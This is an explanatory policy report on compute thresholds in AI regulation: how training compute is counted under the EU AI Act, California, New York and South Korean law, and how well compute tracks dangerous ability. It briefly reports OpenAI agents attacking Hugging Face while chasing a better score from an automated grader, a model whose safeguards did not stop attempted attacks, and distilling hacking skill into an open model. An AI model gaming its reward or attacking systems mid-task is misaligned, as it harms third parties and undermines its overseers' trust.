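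OpenAI may separately have had to report the attack under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which Article 3 defines by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The strongest argument for a duty to report is that the attack breached such laws, if the five customer data sets contained personal information. The Commission would also have to show that the duty covers a research prototype that OpenAI never put on the market.

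## Training compute as a legal measure: how it is counted and why it was chosen

Outsiders can't tell whether the models behind the Hugging Face attack crossed SB 53's compute threshold, but OpenAI could work it out from its own records. SB 53 doesn't specify how to calculate training compute. OpenAI could use either of two short formulas in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which don't bind companies but explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act.

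### Estimating from the model's size and data

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds up the results, so this "forward pass" takes about two operations per parameter. During training, the algorithm then works backward through the model to find out how much each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six per parameter for every token:

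training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and well under half of the American states' threshold of 10^26. A company that released a new model trained with this much compute would have to notify the Commission but would have no duties under California's frontier law.

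Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the number of parameters. One of the unnamed models in the Commission's annex has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the smaller model exceeds the Commission's rough threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. Counting parameters alone, as the "tens of billions" threshold in Executive Order 14110 does, would rank the two models the other way round.

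The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are instead a "mixture of experts". The developer divides much of the model into sections, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them per token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying by the 40 billion active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Multiplying by all 600 billion gives 5.4 × 10^25, more than five times the threshold. The lower figure is correct, because the chips don't perform operations for parameters that a token doesn't use.

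The Commission offers the formula only for some large dense models. For other models, a company can multiply the number of passes during training by the number of operations in each full forward and backward pass. This method also counts work the formula omits, such as comparing each token with the others in the same passage. That work is usually a small part of the total, but it grows with the length of the passage, so a company that trains on very long documents should include it.

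### Estimating from the chips

A company can also start from its hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and averages 40 percent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same rate, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 145 days.

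Utilization is the hardest of the four quantities to know in advance. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from one another or stand idle after a fault. An error in estimating utilization would hardly matter in the 90-day example, since even 50 percent utilization gives only 7.8 × 10^25. In a 150-day run, it could change the model's legal status. At 35 percent the total is 9.1 × 10^25, and at 40 percent it is 1.04 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model in California.

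Peak speed needs care too, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. A company that switches to a less precise format may finish sooner, but its total stays the same if the model and data don't change. The state laws also count whole-number operations, but the AI Act doesn't, so a developer that moved part of its training to whole numbers would lower its total under the Act without making the model any weaker. For this reason, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advised the EU to refer simply to "operations".

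The Commission accepts an estimate that the company believes is accurate to within 30 percent. If a company reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold. A company that notifies the Commission must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it was calculated. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method wasn't critical, since the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. That is reasonable for a model far from a threshold, but it doesn't help a company whose model is close to one.

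### What goes into the total

Under the European Commission's general rule, a company should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, not just the main training run. This includes fine-tuning and, on the natural reading, the attempts a model makes at problems during reinforcement learning. It also includes generating synthetic data, meaning training examples written by an AI model, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges the weights of two models, it must add together the compute that went into both.

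A company can leave out:

- tests that don't improve the model, including red-teaming;
- failed experiments, and research that only taught its staff something;
- the training of separate models that score the main model's answers in reinforcement learning;
- the training of a "parent" model whose abilities it passes on to the new one.

SB 53's rule is much shorter. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the compute total covers the first training run as well as any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". The law doesn't mention synthetic data, merged models or failed experiments. A company could argue that generating synthetic data is preparation for training rather than part of it, and California has no equivalent of the Commission's annex to settle this.

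The difference matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large parent. Suppose a company trains a parent with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens of private training data. The parent uses 500 billion parameters per token, and generation requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter, so this step takes 10^25 FLOP. Training a student with 100 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU counts both amounts, so the student's total is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk applies. In California, the student is far below the threshold whether or not the compute used to generate the data counts. The company is still a frontier developer there because the parent is a frontier model, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the student.

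New York's original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as models distilled from a frontier model. The March 2026 amendments removed both the cost condition and the distillation rule, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, which is less than either California or the EU counts. They argue that research on the link between compute and performance mostly concerns pre-training, and that developers modify models too often to repeat the calculation after each change. They also found that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to pre-training compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. This last argument has weakened since 2024, as developers have greatly expanded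 reinforcement learning. California and the EU were right to count reinforcement learning, because otherwise a company could move more of its training into that later stage and report a lower total for an equally capable model.

### Modifying another company's model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a business that adapts a model someone else has trained becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said businesses that make only small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

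A business that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it must use a substitute limit. If the original model has systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The original developer's secrecy can therefore increase a customer's legal burden. A business that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the last example stays below the limit if it knows how much compute the original took. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, it exceeds the substitute limit and takes on the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk.

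The one-third rule is a poor guide to danger, because someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The Commission bases the rule on responsibility, since it considers that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should plan for smaller ones. The Commission also concedes that few current modifications meet the criterion.

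SB 53 is less clear about companies that modify existing models. The better reading is that a start-up that fine-tunes another developer's model is a frontier developer only if its own training reaches 10^26 operations, because the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train the model. But the total includes the original run, so one could argue that a start-up that briefly fine-tunes a model above the threshold has trained a frontier model. New York's law excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but that description doesn't settle whether the law covers a company that retrains one. California's vetoed SB 1047 treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

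### Scaling laws

All this counting would be pointless if compute had nothing to do with ability. The main evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training many models on different amounts of compute. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, including text it hasn't seen before. Loss falls smoothly as compute increases, roughly according to the formula

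loss ≈ a × compute^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to their results. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A model at California's threshold would then have a loss about 11 percent lower than a similar model at the EU's, and the next 11 percent would take ten times as much compute again. The pattern assumes that the developer divides the extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more data.

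Better prediction generally brings better performance on practical tasks, but not at a steady rate. While developing GPT-3, OpenAI found that its smaller models scored almost zero on a test of arithmetic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, reports that scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored, since a test that accepts only the exact answer gives no credit for getting closer. Even if they are right, the jumps still matter to a regulator, because an attempt to break into a power station also either works or fails.

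Scaling laws summarize past experiments and might not hold for future training methods. They are also much less established outside general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the 2023 order's separate threshold for biological models made sense, because specialized biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute and depend more on data quality.

### The case for compute

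The argument for compute thresholds rests mainly on a premise drawn from scaling laws, that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore potentially more dangerous. Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law and AI add five practical advantages.

A company can estimate training compute before training begins, and has to do so anyway to reserve and budget for thousands of chips. Because this estimate is available before training, unlike the results of tests on a finished model, a legislature can use it to impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft.

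Training compute is also easy to measure. An engineer with the right records can apply either formula in minutes, whereas testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon takes specialists and sometimes secret information. Compute is a single number that works for any model, and it doesn't go out of date as benchmarks do when models start to get every question right. There was no agreed standard for counting compute when both works appeared, and the differences between California and the EU show that the lack of one is still a problem.

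In principle, outsiders can check the figure without seeing the company's data or designs. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and the 90-day run described earlier would appear on a bill as 43.2 million chip-hours. At full speed, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. To exceed 10^26, they would need more than 64 percent utilization, which is higher than large training runs usually achieve. An official with only the bill could conclude that the model was probably below the threshold. But California hasn't arranged for anyone to make this check. SB 53 doesn't require cloud companies to report their customers' use, and a developer that owns its data centers gets no such bill.

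With the same methods, a company that halves its compute gets a weaker model, so reducing compute to escape the law means giving up some of the ability the law is meant to regulate. Making a model do badly on a test would be much easier. A company could still count its compute dishonestly or creatively, for example by splitting a run among contractors. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and the Institute's article cites estimates that these improvements have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, in about two and a half years a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today. Heim and Koessler call this progress rather than evasion, which is fair to the developers, but the threshold fails to cover the model in either case.

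Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers, because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that chips for the final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These figures look low. At their rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, the 90-day run would cost about $78 million and reach only 6 × 10^25 operations. Even so, no university laboratory or small start-up will cross 10^26 by accident. Protecting smaller companies was one of California's stated aims, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists excluding models below the threshold among the concessions to the bill's opponents. This protection will weaken as compute gets cheaper. If the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as it has for machine-learning chips, a $70 million run will cost $7 million in about seven years.

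### A filter, not a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, but that each link is imperfect and the errors accumulate. In the simplest statistical model, correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for these three links would give a correlation of only about 0.5 between compute and risk. The link between capability and risk is especially weak, because risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

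They therefore recommend compute as an "initial filter". A company whose model exceeds the threshold should notify the government and test the model, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions, such as strong security for the weights, can begin at the threshold, provided the company may relax them if the model turns out to be harmless. In general, a crude measure should trigger only light or temporary duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches the same conclusion.

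Regulators use similar filters elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform with 44 million may be just as harmful, but officials can count users far more easily than they can measure harm.

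The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' limited purpose as an initial filter. Their reply works for harmless models above the threshold, provided the law has a second stage at which those models can be exempted. The EU has such a stage, but California doesn't. The reply is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter doesn't prompt anyone to examine them. A government needs another way to find those models, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model regardless of its compute.

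### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Neither the 2023 executive order nor the AI Act contains a calculation linking its threshold to a level of danger. Both thresholds are easier to understand by comparison with the models of the time, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. According to the Institute's article, the American threshold of 10^26 is roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, which implies about 2 × 10^25 for that model. The American threshold was above every known model in 2023, while the European one included GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

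The two thresholds fit different purposes. Heim and Koessler explain that a threshold above the frontier concentrates on future models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict, but may miss existing models that are already risky. A threshold at the frontier also covers the best current models, so a government can verify what companies report about them. The higher threshold suited an order meant to give early warning of new models, while the lower one suited the AI Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities.

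Critics object that neither number has a strong technical basis, and they are largely right. Both are round powers of ten, and no experiment has shown that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The two thresholds also differ by a factor of ten, although they address many of the same dangers. Heim and Koessler themselves acknowledge great uncertainty about the risk from models at different levels of compute. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, includes compute thresholds among the "blunt" obligations in South Korea's law.

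The European Commission did give evidence for its lower figure of 10^23, which helps to identify general-purpose models. It calculated the compute of eight models with roughly one billion parameters and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23. But the threshold depended on which models the Commission compared. After a public consultation, it dropped several smaller research models and changed the threshold.

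A compute threshold used as a filter doesn't need to mark an exact scientific boundary. Setting it near the frontier is sensible because nobody yet has much experience with the models above it, but that reason holds only while the number stays near the frontier. Legislators have instead copied 10^26 from the now-rescinded federal order into SB 1047 and then into the California, New York and Illinois laws. The South Korean government cited the American figure when it set its own.

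| Law | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Indicates that the model is general-purpose | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Creates a presumption that the provider can contest | August 2, 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Makes a foundation model a frontier model | January 1, 2026 |
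| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Meets one of three conditions for safety duties | January 22, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Makes a foundation model a frontier model | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Makes a foundation model a frontier model | January 1, 2027 |

South Korea sets its compute threshold in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act. The science ministry's notice of the decree put the threshold at a cumulative total of at least 10^26 FLOP, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry kept the decree largely as drafted. The decree took effect together with the Act. The lawyer Eichen's summary, *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, mistakenly gives the unit as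 operations per second.

According to Eichen, the system must also represent the state of the art and have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. South Korea also has a one-third rule for companies that modify models, but it is based on the share of parameters a company retrains rather than the compute it uses. Since ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter with little compute, that rule could apply to much smaller projects than the European one.

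South Korea's safety duties probably would not apply to the harmless translation model that the American state laws would cover, because the model is unlikely to meet the condition about widespread effects. But a South Korean developer has to judge how much harm its model could do before it knows whether the duties apply, and compute thresholds were meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

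## How well training compute tracks dangerous ability

Compute thresholds are based on the premise that more training compute makes a model more capable and therefore more dangerous. The link between compute and ability is strong when little else changes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Within each family, the logarithm of task length rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

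A regulator has to compare models from different companies and years, whose training methods differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. By its central estimates, ten times as much compute raises a model's score by about 0.39 points, while a year of better methods raises it by about 0.30 points with no extra compute. A company with a tenth of a competitor's compute could therefore match the competitor's score by training its model about 16 months later. The European and American thresholds also differ by a factor of ten.

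Training compute still helps distinguish the abilities of general models when the amounts used differ widely. Nobody expects a general model trained with 10^20 FLOP to plan a cyberattack. Compute is weakest as a guide to dangerous ability among models within roughly a factor of ten of each other, which are the models a threshold near the frontier has to sort.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expected, because many recent gains came from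 better algorithms. Progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. McCandlish added that compute remains an important foundation for AI research.

Leading developers usually keep these totals secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure would hurt Anthropic competitively. It also makes Anthropic look good, since the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their figures. But since June the company has recommended a lower threshold, which would probably cover more of its own models, so it isn't using the disclosure to argue for lighter regulation.

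McCandlish gave no total for any individual model and no accounting method. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. It remains unclear whether the figure also includes synthetic data or the training of a larger model from which a smaller one learned. "Most" is also a weak claim, because small models count as releases too. The important claim is that some models below 10^26 advanced the frontier, but McCandlish didn't name them or the tests on which they led.

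In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, guesses that several Claude Opus 4 models are below 10^26. Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models could all be above it. Nesov also suggests that one of the Opus models may have learned partly from Mythos 5. If so, Mythos 5's larger training run contributed to the Opus model's abilities but isn't counted in that model's training compute.

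The disclosure showed how unreliable outside estimates can be. Nesov had put the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26, which is at least three times too high if those models are below 10^26. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gave 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 but labeled the figure speculative, with a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a note from Anthropic saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be "much bigger".

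Estimates for other companies' leading models are close to 10^27. Our World in Data's highest estimate for these models is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Its figures come from the research group Epoch AI, whose database has no estimate for about half of all notable models, including many of the newest. Epoch also combines benchmark results into a general index of ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

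Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute Fable took. Nesov guessed 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5 in *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, and now considers 3 × 10^26 possible for the first Fable 5 model. Fable scored slightly below GPT-6 Astra, using a third as much compute if the lower figure is right and more compute if the higher one is.

The disclosure matters legally even if Anthropic's largest models make it a frontier developer. SB 53 would not require it to publish a transparency report for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, or to report a critical safety incident involving that model, even if the model had advanced the frontier.

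McCandlish also said that the Hugging Face incident escaped regulation because the rules rely on a compute threshold. That would explain why California's emergency office received no mandatory report, but Anthropic has no access to OpenAI's compute totals, and the office's spokesperson referred to kinds of incident, which may indicate a different reason. Nesov's earlier estimates suggest that GPT-5.6, a version of which took part in the attack, may have reached about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would put it above the threshold.

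### Better algorithms

McCandlish's explanation, better algorithms, is the most general reason why training compute doesn't reliably track ability. For example, a developer that removes duplicate pages from its training data can teach a model as much with fewer tokens, and therefore fewer operations. Researchers measure such progress by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls each year.

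Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls. They first used Meta's Llama models to measure how much a model's score rises with compute when the training method stays the same. They then attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed falls about sixfold each year, but the result depends heavily on the choice of Llama family, and the estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

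In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho compares several such estimates, most between threefold and twentyfold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. Its sixtyfold figure weights some levels more than others, and the unweighted median is sixteenfold.

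Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, which costs about $125 million at the rental price and utilization of the 90-day run in the previous section. The table shows the projected requirements for training a model with the same ability two years later, if chip prices don't fall.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the figure | Compute two years later | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
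| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | $31 million |
| 3× | Older studies cited by Epoch AI | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $14 million |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.5 million |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.3 million |
| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP | $50,000 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the new model would be far below the American threshold, and at sixfold or faster it would also be below the European one. These figures cover only the final training run. A company would also need the new methods, which leading developers keep secret, or the money and staff to discover them through its own experiments.

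These estimates rest on poor data. Researchers rarely know how much compute a model was trained with, and developers can tune models to score well on benchmarks without making them equally useful in practice. A few unusual models can also distort the trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain recurred every month, the yearly gain would be about 244 million-fold.

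A more fundamental objection is that some improvements help only large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from companies using more compute on a few good ideas. This is reassuring about hobbyists with small budgets, but less so about a company training at 10^25 FLOP, which already works at a scale where such ideas help. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so their results for modern models are extrapolations.

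Defenders of compute thresholds can also point out that developers use efficient methods to build better models, not just to match old ones with less compute, so the most capable models may still be among those trained with the most compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this, finding that scaling was the main source of progress at the frontier on a public leaderboard that ran from 2022 to 2025. But the analysis excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and lacks data on many large proprietary models.

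This defense works best if danger is relative, as under the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, but it doesn't help if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments would then have to keep lowering their thresholds. Eventually, people could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

Heim and Koessler considered a measure called effective compute "highly promising". It multiplies the number of operations used in training by the gain in efficiency since some earlier date, which would in principle correct for better algorithms. But the range in Epoch AI's article implies a correction over two years of between a factor of four and a factor of 2,500, which is far too uncertain to decide a company's legal duties.

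### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without any change to its pre-training. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, for example, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model may learn to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, but these skills don't necessarily make it better at predicting the next word.

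*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides the newest evidence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote it in reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures. "Ability" is the score on Anthropic's own index, and a lower loss is better.

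| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four, yet it scores below both o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

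This evidence is stronger against counting only pre-training compute than against the thresholds in force, because California and the EU also count compute used in reinforcement learning. A full count for o3 would be higher than its pre-training compute. But full counts can also rank models' abilities in the wrong order. Bengio and colleagues report that GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of benchmarks. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gap as large as a typical year's progress at the frontier.

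Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 explanation for the reversal, that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The same article predicted that GPT-6 would probably not use less compute. GPT-6 Astra now has the highest training compute estimate on record, so the reversal may have been temporary. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier laws assumed continued growth in pre-training just when it might be "hitting a wall". Reinforcement learning became as important as Caputo implied, but the largest training runs kept growing too.

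Kaplan also objects that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents were trying to get a better grade from an automated scorer, the kind of behavior that badly designed rewards can encourage. Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training would create this incentive, but a threshold that counts every stage of training doesn't.

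### Learning from a larger model

Distillation also makes a model more capable than its training compute would suggest, because the student model learns from a stronger teacher model's outputs. Ordinary text contains many mistakes and irrelevant passages, while a strong teacher can produce worked solutions to exactly the problems the student should learn. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 3 percent of the training compute.

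*CyberFactory* (2026) applies a similar method to hacking. It turns public records of real software flaws into exercises that a computer can run and check. It gives a teacher model written guidance on how to investigate a flaw, then trains an open-weight model, OpenAegis, on the teacher's successful attempts. With an hour for each problem, OpenAegis solved 58.1 percent of the CyberGym benchmark on the first try. It also learned the teacher's systematic way of working without receiving the guidance itself.

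Distillation arguably spreads abilities more than it creates them. If a student model can do only what its parent model can, someone must first have trained the parent, and a threshold can cover that developer. But covering the parent's developer protects the public only while that developer controls who can train other models on the parent. If the parent's weights are free to download, or another company secretly collects its answers, the student's developer may have no duties. The EU's rule on synthetic data closes part of this gap.

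### Computation spent on answering

A user can also get better results from a finished model by running it for longer or having it try repeatedly. If a model has a 1 percent chance of breaking into a server on each independent attempt, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts suit hacking especially well, since an attacker knows at once which one worked. They are less useful for making a toxin, where someone has to test each recipe in a laboratory.

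Training thresholds don't count the computation used to run a model after training, which is tiny by comparison. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 1,000 tokens per attempt, 10,000 attempts take 2 × 10^18 operations, or one fifty-millionth of a 10^26-operation threshold. A long investigation by hundreds of agents would take far more, but a developer couldn't predict the total before training.

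Epoch AI cites a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that a single improvement made after pre-training, such as better prompting or access to tools, usually raised performance as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach, because a customer could raise a model from below the threshold to the level of models above it by using more computation when running it. But the paper also says that extra computation eventually stops helping unless researchers find better ways to use it, so most of a 100,000-fold increase for a GPT-4-level model might be wasted. In at least one published test, however, performance kept rising across a 10,000-fold increase.

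Defenders of training thresholds can add that extra computation at use improves large models too, so the model with more training may stay ahead. Even then, a fixed threshold would no longer correspond to the same level of ability. Counting computation at use would not easily fix this, because whether a model was covered would depend on what each customer did with it.

### Biology models

All these comparisons concern general-purpose models. Specialized biology models need much less compute because they train on one kind of data for a narrow set of tasks. Executive Order 14110 therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for them.

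The best available evidence on that threshold comes from *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), which reports that the protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it about sixfold and that many others were within a factor of ten. Yet these models didn't appear to pose a clearly different risk from earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Hooker names two models with biological abilities, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, that would probably have avoided it this way.

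These cases show that no single compute threshold suits every kind of model, though they don't establish that a model trained with 10^23 operations can help cause an epidemic. A protein model trained with six times the compute of the biology threshold is still more than 150 times below the general threshold of 10^26, so the general threshold doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. A separate biology threshold is a reasonable solution, but the three state laws don't contain one.

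### Tests of dangerous skills

Most of the evidence so far is about general ability, while the laws address particular skills such as hacking, which general ability doesn't always predict. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and several did worse on a test involving images. A company can train a model for one skill, so two models with equal compute and equal general ability may differ greatly in how well they attack a network.

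No published study appears to directly compare the training compute of many recent models with their measured skill in cyberattack or biological weapons. Government institutes have some of the test scores, and developers keep most of the compute totals secret.

On July 23, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, up from 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model but well behind the leading closed models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The eight-point gain is a difference of about three flaws, so the result is uncertain. Even a precise score couldn't show whether dangerous ability tracks training compute without reliable compute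 totals for the models compared.

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, studied how much computing power it takes to use small models for harm. Using data on more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the model size needed to reach one fixed score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then divided past campaigns of fraud, disinformation and fake audio or video into tasks, and estimated that ten V100 chips would be enough to automate every campaign studied. These chips are an older type, and ten of them sell second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total.

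Puri assumes in the simulations that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the work, and acknowledges that this isn't fully proven. Most of the simulated harms would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the simulations are evidence that small models can do widespread damage, but not that they can cause a catastrophe. Puri also found that ordinary commercial and academic work, such as predicting protein structures, needs more computing power than the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate work.

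### Hooker's critique, two years later

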